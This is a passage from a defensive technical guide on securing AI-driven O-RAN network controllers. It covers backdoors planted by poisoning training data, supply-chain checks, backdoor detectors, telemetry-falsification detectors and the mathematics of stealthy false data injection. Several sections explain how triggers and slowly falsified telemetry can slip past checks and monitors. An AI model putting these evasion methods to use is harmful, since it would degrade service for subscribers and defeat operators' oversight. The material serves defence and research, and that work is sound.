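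The collapse at 25 per cent is hard to interpret. One explanation the team offers is that heavy tampering made the controller choose the target action all the time. Such a controller would fail an ordinary acceptance test, but its success rate should be near 100 per cent, unless the measure leaves out actions it would have taken anyway. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that heavy poisoning will be easy to detect.

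Rejecting impossible values would have stopped one of the triggers. The other used two values within the normal range, but neither ever occurred in the recorded data, so it could have been caught too. A more careful attacker could avoid both checks by choosing an unusual combination of familiar values.

On a live test network with one base station and one broadband phone, the team then ran an xApp trained with 10 per cent of its observations altered. The xApp gave the phone's slice about 30 blocks on average until the team introduced the trigger, about 21 seconds into the run. The allocation then dropped to 3 blocks and the phone's throughput fell by 87 per cent on average, with brief recoveries when the trigger failed. The poisoned xApp gave reasonable service before the trigger, but the team didn't run a clean xApp for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the poisoned one performed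 as well.

To set off a backdoor, an attacker has to get the trigger into live telemetry. Lacava and colleagues consider attackers who alter E2 messages or the RIC's shared database, and the protections described earlier make both harder. Some triggers might not require tampering with either, since an attacker can change the number of phones in a cell by bringing phones there.

### From supplier to running system

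An operator that buys an application can check it at several points, and each check leaves something out.

| Stage | Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Records of training data, software and components | Where the supplier says each part came from | Tampering that the supplier didn't notice or record |
| Delivery | Digital signature | Who signed the package, and that nobody has changed it since | Harmful content that was there before signing |
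| Before installation | Image scan | No known flaws or malware in the files | New flaws, and behaviour learned by the model |
| Before installation | Trial in a test cell | Acceptable performance in the conditions tried | A trigger that never appeared |
| Installation | Permissions | Which data and commands the application can use | Misuse of permitted access |
| Operation | Isolation | Which routes to other software are closed | Harm through routes that remain open |
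| Update | All of the above, repeated | The same for the new version | The same for the new version |

Verifying a signature takes milliseconds, but it doesn't help in one of Riggio's scenarios, where an intruder compromises the supplier's build system months before release and the supplier unknowingly ships the malicious version as its own. The malicious code stays dormant for a while after installation and then acts only under certain network loads. Riggio says that O-RAN's specifications don't require signatures on rApp packages. An operator can still require them by contract, and should make sure the signature covers the model file as well as the program.

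Applications arrive as container images, bundles of files that the platform uses to start them. A scanner compares these files with lists of known flaws and malware. *Attack Vector Evaluation and Adversary Simulation using xApps* (Dieterich, 2025) shows why this check matters. The thesis found weaknesses in image security and the deployment process on the reference platform of the O-RAN Software Community, a project that publishes open-source O-RAN code. Dieterich also built malicious xApps and deployed them there. But a scanner won't find a learned backdoor, because a model consists largely of numbers and there is no list of harmful numbers to compare them with.

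A trial in a test cell is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. If the six-cell controller reads each load to the nearest 10 per cent, there are 11<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 million, combinations of loads. Trying one combination a second would take about 20 days. If the trigger is a particular pair of combinations in two successive seconds, trying every pair would take nearly 100,000 years. A simulator can run faster than real time, but the operator still can't try everything.

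### Permissions and isolation

Permissions are useful even if an application isn't malicious, because an intruder who takes it over inherits its access. Riggio tested three levels of read access in an emulated network, measuring how long an rApp took to reconstruct what the paper calls a "UE mobility signature" for phones. Riggio calculated this signature from hourly handover success rates for whole cells, not from one person's movements. The rApp took 4.7 hours on average with access to all telemetry, and 14.3 hours with only cell loads and handover records. With cell loads alone it failed within the 24-hour test, which was inevitable because cell loads don't include handover success rates. The experiment confirms that withholding data prevents an application from using it, but the times don't show how quickly somebody could track a subscriber.

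Write access needs tighter limits. According to Riggio, the reference platform's policy service checks only a policy's format and whether its values lie within the declared limits, so a policy that cuts a slice's guaranteed data rate by 25 per cent can pass. The xApps on the near-real-time RIC then carry it out without checking whether it makes sense.

The platform also has to keep applications from reaching things outside their permissions. Salim and Lin, in *Open RAN*, describe three ways in which an installed xApp could disrupt the reference platform:

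- It could shut down every E2 service on the RIC through a management function that had no access control.
- It could crash the component that handles E2 messages by sending a reply to a request that nobody had made. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2023-41628.
- It could impersonate that component on the local network and redirect E2 traffic through itself, which might expose data meant for other xApps.

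Phones might stay connected in all three cases, since O-RAN's design allows base stations to work without E2 services. But the six-cell controller would lose its telemetry and be unable to send commands. Dieterich also found that the platform's isolation and access control fell short of the O-RAN Alliance's own recommendations.

A commercial RIC may not have these flaws, so an operator can ask its supplier about each one. The operator can also check a default setting that Riggio highlights in Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. Unless the operator turns it off, each container receives a credential for the system that controls the others. If the operator also leaves traffic between applications unrestricted, a compromised rApp may reach data meant for other applications.

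### Watching for changes after installation

Dormant code can pass every check before installation, so Riggio also tested whether an operator could detect changes in an rApp's policies. A test rApp shifted its policy settings by up to 20 per cent of their range. A detector compared recent policies with honest ones and raised an alarm when their distributions differed by more than 0.10 bits.

A 5 per cent shift went undetected. A 10 per cent shift produced a difference of 0.09 bits over 50 policies, just under the alarm level, and 0.31 bits over 200, above it. Shifts of 15 per cent or more stood out even over short periods. Riggio concludes that shifts below about 12 per cent are undetectable however long the operator watches, but the 10 per cent result over 200 policies contradicts this, so the limit seems to hold only for the shorter periods.

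Collecting 200 policies takes a little over three minutes if an rApp issues one a second, but 50 hours if it issues one every 15 minutes. The detector also examined each setting separately, so an rApp could evade it by changing the combinations of settings while keeping each setting's usual pattern.

Updated applications need to be checked again because a new version may contain a new model. Repeating every check for every update would be slow, and Riggio suggests full certification for rApps that can write policies and lighter checks for those that only read data. An application may also keep access that its new version no longer uses, so Riggio recommends reviewing permissions at least every three months.

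### Searching a model for a backdoor

The largest body of evidence on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Teams received collections of clean and backdoored models and built detectors to tell them apart. A common measure of success is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

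Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, report average detector scores of 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950 for three sets of reinforcement-learning models. These results are strong, but the averages exclude detectors that missed a qualifying threshold, and the models performed simulated tasks unrelated to telephone networks. Reese and colleagues also warn that detectors easily overfit to the models they were built on.

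Some of the detailed results are less encouraging. In one set, detectors were right 94.9 per cent of the time on models that scored lower at their ordinary task, but only 85.4 per cent of the time on those that scored higher, so better controllers may be harder to check. With one trigger pattern, accuracy fell to 29 per cent, although that figure is based on only 17 results.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, it will flag 9 of those and 99 clean ones, so 11 in 12 alarms will be false. The operator should therefore investigate an alarm further before accusing a supplier.

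The programme's two main methods were examining a model's internal numbers for anomalies and working backwards from the model to a likely trigger. Many detectors need access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding hidden triggers using only a simulator and the model's inputs and outputs. It tries sequences of events that an attacker could cause and concentrates on those that seem to lead to poor performance. This search can find triggers that unfold over many steps, which ordinary trials would almost certainly miss. In a simulated O-RAN network with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection success rate by more than 61 percentage points. However, it can find only triggers that the simulator can reproduce, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is clean.

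### Filtering out the trigger

An operator that can't inspect a model can try to remove triggers from its inputs. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, use the fact that network measurements tend to rise and fall together. Their filter learns the main patterns of variation from clean telemetry and discards whatever doesn't fit them. If *s* is the list of measurements, *μ* their average and *U* a table describing the main patterns, the filtered list is

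*ŝ* = *μ* + *UU*<sup>T</sup>(*s* − *μ*)

Suppose two measurements, after rescaling, are normally equal and each have a mean of zero. The true values are (1, 1), and an attacker adds a trigger of (0.5, −0.5), so without the filter the controller would receive (1.5, 0.5). The filter replaces both values with their average, which restores (1, 1). A trigger of (0.5, 0.5) would instead produce (1.5, 1.5), and the filter would leave these values unchanged because they are equal.

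Uddin and colleagues tested four kinds of backdoor, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on a simplified xApp with one normal action and one harmful action. The filter fully restored performance and blocked at least 99.5 per cent of attacks. However, the team had built those triggers to lie outside the normal patterns, where the formula always removes them. When the triggers lay within the normal patterns, the accompanying detector did no better than chance. A more flexible classifier still separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, but training one would normally require examples of the trigger, which an operator wouldn't have.

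Filtering can also discard genuine information about a rare event, such as a sudden equipment failure, if nothing like it occurred in the clean telemetry. And it may not suit networks where several learned controllers interact, because *BehaviorGuard* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this approach supports only a single controller.

If any of these methods finds a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because the methods they tested can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee that nothing remains. The replacement should come from training data and software that the operator has reason to trust, or it may contain the same backdoor. Even then, a trigger made of ordinary evening loads could escape every check, so the operator also needs to limit what the controller is allowed to do.

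## Detecting false telemetry during operation

A controller that passed every check before installation can still receive false telemetry once it is running. An operator can look for false telemetry by checking whether measurements that should agree do. The operator can also train a program on normal telemetry to flag anything unusual.

### Checking measurements against one another

Some measurements have to agree because of how networks work. Data that leaves one end of a cable should arrive at the other, and nearly all the data that enters a router should leave it again. Similarly, in the six-cell network, if cell 2 hands four phones to cell 3, cell 3 should report four arrivals. The amount of data that the central unit sends towards cell 4 should roughly match the throughput that the cell's distributed unit reports.

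A simple range check is much weaker than a comparison between separate measurements. If an attacker changes a cell's reported load from 90 per cent to 30, the range check accepts the false figure because 30 per cent is a possible load. The figure looks suspicious only when compared with a second measurement, such as the central unit's count of the data sent to that cell.

The best evidence for checks of this kind comes from a wide-area network that links a cloud company's data centres. A central controller chooses the paths through the network, using a table of the traffic demand between each pair of routers and a map of the working links. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports on all major outages in one such network over five years. More than a third of the outages began with inputs that didn't match the network's true state.

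In one of these outages, a faulty software update sent the controller a map before all the routers had replied. The map lacked about a third of the available capacity, but it passed the existing checks, which confirmed that it wasn't empty and that no region was missing entirely. The controller chose the best possible paths for that map but couldn't fit all the traffic in, which led to throttling and congestion.

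### How CrossCheck works

CrossCheck compares the controller's inputs with raw readings from the routers. It collects these readings separately and stores them in its own database, so a fault in the controller's data systems is less likely to affect both the inputs and the readings.

Router readings can also be wrong, so CrossCheck begins by estimating the true load on each link. For a link from router X to router Y, it has five estimates:

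- the count of data that X sent
- the count of data that Y received
- the load implied by the demand table and the routers' paths
- the load implied by the other traffic at X
- the load implied by the other traffic at Y.

Suppose 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic enter router X, and its other outgoing links carry 50 and 70. The link to Y must then carry 200 − 120 = 80. CrossCheck treats estimates within 5 per cent of each other as votes for the same value and chooses the value with the most support. It first settles the load on the link with the strongest agreement, then uses that result to judge the other links. If the counters on only one link are wrong, and the demands and paths are right, CrossCheck always recovers the correct load.

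CrossCheck then compares each link's estimated load with the load implied by the demand table. A faulty counter causes disagreement near one router, while a wrong demand causes it along the traffic's whole path. Some disagreement is normal, partly because paths change while the measurements are being collected. In the production network, the gap was within 5.6 per cent on three quarters of the links but more than 15.3 per cent on one link in 20. CrossCheck therefore accepts the demand table if the two loads agree to within about 5.6 per cent on more than 71.4 per cent of links. Krentsel and colleagues derived both limits from two weeks of normal operation.

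They also had to correct for harmless differences. Some routers counted packet headers, which the demand table left out, and this created a steady gap of 2 per cent. An operator adding checks to a radio network should expect similar differences and allow time to find them before turning on any alarms.

### CrossCheck in production

For four weeks, Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck alongside the live controller without letting it intervene. CrossCheck raised no false alarms and caught the one known fault, a bug that doubled every demand in a copy of the database. Staff had taken most of three days to notice the bug. In a separate test on stored data, it also caught a false map that had taken every healthy link at one router out of use and caused an outage.

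CrossCheck's four weeks without a false alarm are encouraging but a limited sample. If it gave a verdict every five minutes, it gave about 8,000 in that time. Having no false alarms among them is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.04 per cent, or one false alarm every nine days.

Simulations using the network's real traffic covered more kinds of fault. When demands were missing, CrossCheck detected every case in which total demand changed by at least 5 per cent, and 74 per cent of those in which it changed by 2 to 3 per cent. It raised no false alarms when up to 30 per cent of the counters were set to zero. Detection was harder in a small network of 12 routers when some demands rose and others fell, because the errors could cancel out on shared links. Small networks have fewer relations to check, which is a drawback for an operator with six cells.

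Each verdict took about 10 seconds. That is fast enough for a controller that acts every few minutes, but the six-cell controller would have made ten decisions in that time. Its operator would need simpler checks, such as comparing two counts for each cell.

Krentsel and colleagues modelled bugs, but an attacker can choose errors more carefully. About 75 per cent of links are expected to agree in normal conditions, and CrossCheck raises an alarm when agreement falls to 71.4 per cent. In a network with 1,000 links, about 36 more could disagree before the alarm. An attacker trying to overload a single link might be able to stay within that allowance.

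### False values that agree with one another

An attacker can also avoid creating any disagreement at all. Computer scientists exposed this problem in the systems that monitor electricity grids.

A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the missing quantities from its meters. In the simplest model, the *m* meter readings *z* depend on the *n* unknown quantities *x*, called the state:

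*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The table *H* describes how the grid's layout and equipment connect the state to the readings, and *e* is the meters' ordinary error. There are usually more readings than unknowns, so no state fits them all exactly. The control centre calculates the best fit:

*x̂* = (*H*<sup>T</sup>*WH*)<sup>−1</sup>*H*<sup>T</sup>*Wz*

Here *W* gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. A faulty meter's readings are usually inconsistent with the others and make the residual large, so the control centre raises an alarm if the residual's size exceeds a threshold *τ*.

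Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat this test. The attacker chooses any false change *c* to the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. Putting *z* + *Hc* into the formula gives a new estimate:

*x̂*<sub>new</sub> = *x̂* + (*H*<sup>T</sup>*WH*)<sup>−1</sup>*H*<sup>T</sup>*WHc* = *x̂* + *c*

The new residual is then

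*r*<sub>new</sub> = (*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*

The false readings are the ones the meters would have produced if the state really had changed by *c*, so the estimate moves by exactly *c* and the residual doesn't change. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the unaltered readings also accepts the false ones.

### A case with two cells and three meters

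The same calculation works for network traffic. Suppose cells 4 and 5 share a link to the core network. The two unknowns are the traffic in each cell, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, in megabits per second. One meter measures cell 4, one measures cell 5, and one measures the shared link, which carries *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. The rows of *H* are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

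If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit splits any mismatch evenly among them. Let *d* be the shared-link reading minus the sum of the two cell readings. The estimates are then *z*<sub>1</sub> + *d*/3 and *z*<sub>2</sub> + *d*/3, and the size of the residual is |*d*|/√3. With a typical meter error of 1 megabit per second, a threshold of 2.58 would give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time.

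The true traffic is 90 in cell 4 and 50 in cell 5, and the attacker wants cell 4 to appear to carry 60 less.

| Readings | Cell 4 meter | Cell 5 meter | Shared-link meter | Estimates for cells 4 and 5 | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 91 | 50 | 138 | 90 and 49 | 1.73 |
| Only cell 4 falsified | 31 | 50 | 138 | 50 and 69 | 32.9 |
| Cell 4 and shared link falsified | 31 | 50 | 78 | 30 and 49 | 1.73 |

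Falsifying one meter sets off the alarm. In the last row, the attacker chose *c* = (−60, 0) and added *Hc* = (−60, 0, −60) to the original readings, which left the residual unchanged.

An attacker who can't alter the shared-link meter can still lower cell 4's reading by 60 and raise cell 5's by 60. The total doesn't change, so the residual stays at 1.73. But cell 5 then appears much busier than it is, which the attacker may not want. The meters the attacker can't alter therefore determine which false readings can go undetected.

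### What the attacker needs to know and reach

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations of standard test grids. In the largest, with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to falsify only 10 to insert a chosen error into one quantity. An attacker can also exploit the small mismatch that the threshold tolerates to insert a somewhat larger error, or to attack when the false values can't match perfectly.

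The attacker still has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to reach meters that are often in protected sites. The calculation also uses a simplified, linear model of power flow, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. Experienced staff might notice odd results, but a controller that acts by itself every second would remove that last safeguard.

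Traffic in a wide-area network follows similar equations, since the load on each link is the sum of the demands that cross it. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, one demand in a network of 150 routers affects about 40 counter readings. CrossCheck would not detect an attacker who changed the demand and all 40 readings to match. An accidental bug is very unlikely to do this, but someone who controls the system that collects the readings could.

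The more recent *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) considers an attacker with less knowledge, who has no internal description of the grid, can alter only some of its sensors, and relies on a learned approximation of how power flows. The paper warns that researchers can overstate an attacker's reach if they overlook that false readings must agree with the unaltered ones. It also argues that how often an attack evades detection is a poor measure of its strength, because false data can go unnoticed yet have little effect.

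Learning can also help the defence. *ROAM* (Ding and Rahman, 2026) used reinforcement learning to keep changing which sensor corresponds to which identifier in a grid's data-collection system, so that an attacker who has calculated a matching set of false values risks applying them to the wrong sensors. On three standard test grids, ROAM detected more than 93 per cent of attacks that the usual residual test would have missed, and fewer than 3 per cent stayed hidden. It detected more than 92 per cent when the attacker also used reinforcement learning and could observe the current arrangement. ROAM's learned program controls the sensor identifiers, not the flow of power, so these results provide little evidence of how a learned grid controller would react to false readings.

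### MARRS: learning what normal reports look like

Fixed relations cover only part of a network's telemetry. Cell 4's load at six o'clock and its load a minute later usually follow a pattern that a program can learn, even though no equation links them.

A common tool for detecting false telemetry is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. If it has trained only on normal telemetry, it rebuilds normal telemetry well and unfamiliar telemetry badly. The detector flags an input if the rebuilding error reaches a threshold *T*.

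Aizikovich used autoencoders in MARRS ("monitoring adversarial RAN reports") to detect the APATE attack, in which a cell that sends false reports attracts phones. MARRS takes 11 measurements for each cell, including its throughput, how many phones joined or left, and the average and spread of their signal strengths. One autoencoder per cell compresses a short sequence of these measurements. A second autoencoder uses the result and the average of the other cells' compressed data to rebuild the cell's original measurements. The rebuilding error should be large if a cell's reports don't fit conditions in the surrounding cells. This works like a consistency check, except that the relations are learned from data instead of specified by an engineer.

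Aizikovich trained MARRS on 10,531 records from the same simulated network, recorded while no cell was sending false reports. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of false reports that the detector caught.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, which looks for outliers | 83.7% | 0.522 | 1 | 0.69 |
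| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data | 87.1% | 0.578 | 0.985 | 0.730 |
| Simple autoencoder | 87.3% | 0.793 | 1 | 0.884 |
| First stage of MARRS alone | 91.7% | 0.932 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Complete MARRS | 99.2% | 0.958 | 1 | 0.978 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = (2 × 0.958 × 1) / 1.958 = 0.978

The improvement from the first stage to the complete system suggests that information from other cells helps. However, Aizikovich chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which requires examples labelled as attacks. An operator that has never recorded an attack has no such examples and may choose a worse threshold. The tests also covered only APATE, which Aizikovich hadn't designed to evade MARRS.

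MARRS flagged about 1 per cent of honest reports, a figure that isn't among the results but can be calculated from them. MARRS missed no attacks, so all its errors were false alarms, which made up 0.8 per cent of the test data. Its precision of 0.958 means it raised about 23 genuine alarms for each false one, so attacks made up about 18 per cent of the data and honest reports about 82 per cent. Dividing 0.8 by 82 gives about 1 per cent.

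### Detecting falsified KPMs

*KPI Poisoning* describes a detector trained on labelled examples of honest and false KPMs. The researchers emulated three base stations and 50 phones for three hours. Every second, each phone produced a record with six measurements, such as its throughput and share of radio capacity. They replaced some records with random values whose average and variability were 1.2 to 1.5 times the real ones.

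The detector caught between 62 and 99 per cent of the false records. It did better when the falsification was larger and when it could examine more consecutive records. An attacker can therefore lower the risk of detection by making smaller changes, but *KPI Poisoning* notes that these will probably do less damage.

Later in 2025, much the same team turned the detector into a working xApp and tested it on a RIC connected to a network emulator (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*). The xApp examined sequences of 10 records and caught 98.3 per cent of the false records when values were 1.2 times their true size, and 99.0 per cent when they were 1.5 times their true size. It wrongly flagged 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of genuine records.

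Checking took an average of 7.1 milliseconds per reporting period for 50 phones and 74 milliseconds for 500. At that rate, a network of six cells with 100 phones each would need about 90 milliseconds of the controller's one-second cycle. About 6,700 phones would take the full second unless the operator added processors. A different type of neural network took a third of the time per record but raised more false alarms.

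These detection rates probably won't carry over directly to a live network. The false records in the test were of the same kind as those in the training data. They also tended to be too high, whereas an attacker who wants to crowd phones into cell 4 must make its load look too low. The emulator left out radio fading and interference, which make honest measurements more erratic. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that unrepresentative training data could cause false alarms or let slow, stealthy falsification go unnoticed.

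The detection xApp stores the records it accepts in a shared database, where other xApps read them. It can catch falsification by a base station or on the E2 link, but someone with write access to the database could change a record after the check. The team assumes that the RIC itself is trustworthy.

### False alarms when every phone reports every second

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent sounds negligible until it applies to every record. If *f* is the rate and *N* is the number of records per second, the expected number of false alarms per day is

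*A* = *f* × *N* × 86,400

The six cells with 600 phones would produce 0.0001 × 600 × 86,400 = 5,184 false alarms a day. A large network with a million active phones would produce 8.64 million a day. MARRS makes one judgement per cell instead of one per phone, but its false-alarm rate is 100 times higher, so with 100 phones in each cell and a judgement every second, it would produce the same number of false alarms.

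Genuine alarms would be hard to find among the false ones. Suppose an attacker falsifies the records of 10 phones in the large network for an hour. The attack produces 36,000 false records, and a detector that catches 98 per cent of them raises 35,280 genuine alarms. Only about 1 in 246 of that day's alarms would be genuine.

One remedy is to wait for several flagged records in a row from the same phone. If false alarms were independent of one another, the results would improve dramatically:

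| Alarm rule | False alarms with 600 phones | False alarms with 1 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged record | 5,184 a day | 8.64 million a day |
| Two in a row | One every two days | 864 a day |
| Three in a row | One every 53 years | One every 12 days |

In practice, false alarms come in clusters. A power cut or a crowd leaving a stadium can make telemetry from many phones unusual for many minutes. A detector that checks 10 records at a time also reuses nine of them in its next check, so one odd record can cause several alarms. The operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole rule on its own network, including on unusual days.

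Aizikovich tested a rule of this kind, which raised an alarm only if most or all of the judgements in a sequence were suspicious. It eliminated every false alarm on the test data but missed more attacks. Waiting also gives an attack time to work. In three seconds, a controller that can move five to eight phones a second could send 15 to 24 phones to the wrong cell.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only discards the flagged record, 5,184 false alarms a day remove one in 10,000 of the six-cell controller's readings, which will hardly affect it. If each alarm goes to an engineer, even 50 a day may be too many. Cutting off a base station requires much stronger evidence. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest it as a possible response to large deviations, but an attacker who could make an uncompromised base station's reports look false might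 use the detector to shut that station down. The self-organizing software in the 2018 experiments had a similar weakness.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector is a model too, so an attacker can build a substitute for it and search for false values that change the controller's decision without triggering the detector. Neither Aizikovich nor Alimohammadi and colleagues tested their detectors against such an attacker, so their results are best read as detection rates for attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to avoid it.

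An attacker may be able to evade a detector by changing telemetry slowly. Suppose that a detector flags any unexplained change of more than 1 percentage point a second in a cell's load. An attacker who lowers cell 4's reported load by half a point a second can take it from 90 to 30 per cent in two minutes without being flagged. If the operator regularly retrains the detector on recent telemetry, the detector could come to treat an even slower change as normal.

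Fixed relations withstand this tactic better because, however slowly the attacker proceeds, cell 4's reported load will eventually be 60 points too low for the amount of data the central unit sends there. That is a good reason to run these checks first and use a learned detector for what they can't cover. The fixed checks won't detect an attacker who fills cell 4 with real downloads. A learned detector may flag the sudden load as unusual, but it could also flag a crowd of legitimate users.

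### Corrupting a detector's inputs

An attacker can corrupt the measurements a detector relies on instead of hiding from it. In *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors*, Knapińska and Furdek (2025) tested this on detectors for optical networks. Their data came from a laboratory network that researchers had attacked by inserting interfering light and rapidly squeezing the fibre to disturb the light's polarization. The detectors used 31 measurements that operators already collect, such as received power and error rates.

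Knapińska and Furdek identified the measurement that most influenced each detector and replaced it with random noise. They also tested faster versions of the detectors that used only the 10 to 12 most useful measurements. The table shows the average drop in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal samples correctly passed.

| Type of detector | Loss with all 31 measurements | Loss with 10 to 12 measurements |
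|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00% | 3.13% |
| Decision trees | 1.43% | 1.59% |
| Support vector machine | 8.70% | 12.54% |
| Average | 3.71% | 5.75% |

The trimmed detectors were faster, in some cases at least twice as fast, and about as accurate on clean data, so an ordinary test would have favoured them. They were weaker only when a measurement was corrupted. For one type of attack, strong interference within the signal's frequency band, trimming increased the average loss from 0.84 to 9 per cent. The untrimmed detectors could fall back on the measurements that had seemed redundant.

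Losses of a few per cent are fairly reassuring, but random noise is a crude form of attack. An attacker who replaced the key measurement with values typical of normal operation might hide more. An operator can repeat the experiment on its own detector with little effort by corrupting one input at a time, then each group of inputs that a single attacker could reach.

Detectors also have difficulty with new kinds of attack. In *Experimental Analysis of Adaptive ML Classifiers for Dynamic Detection* (2025), Knapińska and Furdek trained detectors on five of six attack types and tested them on the sixth. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.819 to 0.936, compared with 0.914 to 0.994 when the training data included every type. At 0.819, a detector could raise no false alarms but miss 36 per cent of the attacks.

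Knapińska and Furdek then updated the neural network after every 100 samples. Its accuracy fell whenever a new type of attack appeared but recovered quickly, and the falls became smaller with each new type. Classifying the new samples and updating the neural network took about 6 milliseconds each time on a laptop. But the updates used labels that correctly identified which samples were attacks. In a live network, an attack that nobody noticed would be labelled as normal in the training data. An operator can reduce this risk by updating the detector only with telemetry that has passed the fixed checks.

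## Choosing which measurements must be trustworthy

Comparing measurements can show an operator that some of them are false, but the controller still needs to know the real loads. Secure state estimation is the study of when it is possible to determine a system's true condition, or state, even though some of its sensors report false values. This depends on how many measurements an attacker can alter and where the remaining ones are. An operator can calculate whether the true state will be recoverable before installing anything.

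### Several sensors, one quantity

Suppose two sensors measure the load of cell 4, and one reads 90 per cent while the other reads 30. At least one reading must be false, but the readings don't show which. If a third sensor also reads 90, and an attacker can alter at most one of the three, the load must be 90, because at least one of the two matching sensors is accurate.

Three sensors measuring the same quantity aren't enough against an attacker who can alter two of them. If the true value is 90, the readings could be 90, 30 and 30, and the majority would be wrong. With four sensors, the readings could be 90, 90, 30 and 30, which is a tie. With five, the accurate sensors always outnumber the false ones.

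Tolerating *q* false sensors generally takes at least 2*q* + 1 sensors. With only 2*q*, the sensors can split into two equal groups, and the readings don't show which group is accurate. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that with 2*q* + 1 sensors, at least *q* + 1 accurate readings agree, so a majority vote recovers the true value.

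Real sensors rarely agree exactly, so an operator would use the median instead of a vote. If three accurate sensors read 89, 90 and 92 and two false ones each read 30, the average is 66 but the median is 89. If at most *q* of 2*q* + 1 sensors are false, the median always lies within the range of the accurate readings.

Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most *q* sensors can be compromised, *q* + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity are enough for detection, because at least one is accurate and its reading will differ from any false value on which the others agree.

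The number *q* counts measurements, not attackers, so a single xApp that can overwrite five load figures makes *q* equal to five.

### What one protected sensor changes

When several sensors measure the same quantity and one of them is protected from the attacker, the operator can use that sensor's reading instead of taking a vote, however many of the others are false.

The other sensors are still useful if the protected one is imprecise. Suppose the protected sensor reads 88 and is accurate to within 5 points. The operator can reject any reading from the other sensors that falls outside 83 to 93 and use the rest for precision. An attacker can still cause an error of up to 10 points, but can't make a busy cell look empty.

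A sensor is protected only against a particular attacker, and only if the protection covers its whole path to the controller.

Protection costs money, so researchers have studied how little is enough. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) examines whether a few carefully chosen trusted nodes can reduce the number of sensors a network needs. For power grids, Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, list guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication links among the protective measures available.

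### When a few sensors reveal the whole network

Most sensors in a network measure different things, so majority voting often isn't possible. But the quantities affect one another, so one sensor's readings can reveal a load it doesn't measure directly. Engineers call a system observable if its measurements over a period fit only one possible state.

Three readings from a counter on one cell can be enough to work out the loads of other cells. For example, three cells in a row might start with loads of 60, 80 and 70 per cent, with a tenth of the difference between each pair of neighbours moving to the quieter cell every second. A counter on cell 1 then reads 60, 62 and 63.5 in successive seconds. The first rise, of 2 points, is a tenth of the difference between cells 1 and 2, so cell 2 must have started at 80. The second rise, of 1.5 points, shows that cell 2 then fell to 77. It lost 2 points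 to cell 1, so it must have lost the other point to cell 3, which therefore started 10 points lower, at 70.

The middle cell is a worse place for the counter, even though it touches both of the others. If the loads are 90, 60 and 30, cell 2 gains 3 points from cell 1 and loses 3 to cell 3, so its counter stays at 60, just as it would if all three cells were at 60.

### The general condition

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, combined this idea with the vote. They describe a system by two equations:

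*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state, such as the loads of all the cells, and *A* describes how it changes from one moment to the next. The readings *y* depend on the state through *C*, and *e* is what the attacker adds to them. The entries of *e* are zero for sensors the attacker can't alter and can be anything for the others.

The state is always recoverable despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*q* sensors. For a single quantity, this gives the earlier rule of 2*q* + 1 sensors, because removing 2*q* of them leaves one. As before, if only 2*q* sensors could tell two states apart, *q* of them might support one state and *q* the other.

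The two cells with three meters from the discussion of false data injection show the difference between noticing and correcting. Cell 4 carries 90 megabits per second, cell 5 carries 50, and their shared link carries 140. If an attacker changes only cell 4's reading, to 30, the mismatch reveals that a meter is false, but there are three explanations:

| If the false meter is on | Cell 4 carries | Cell 5 carries |
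|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 90 | 50 |
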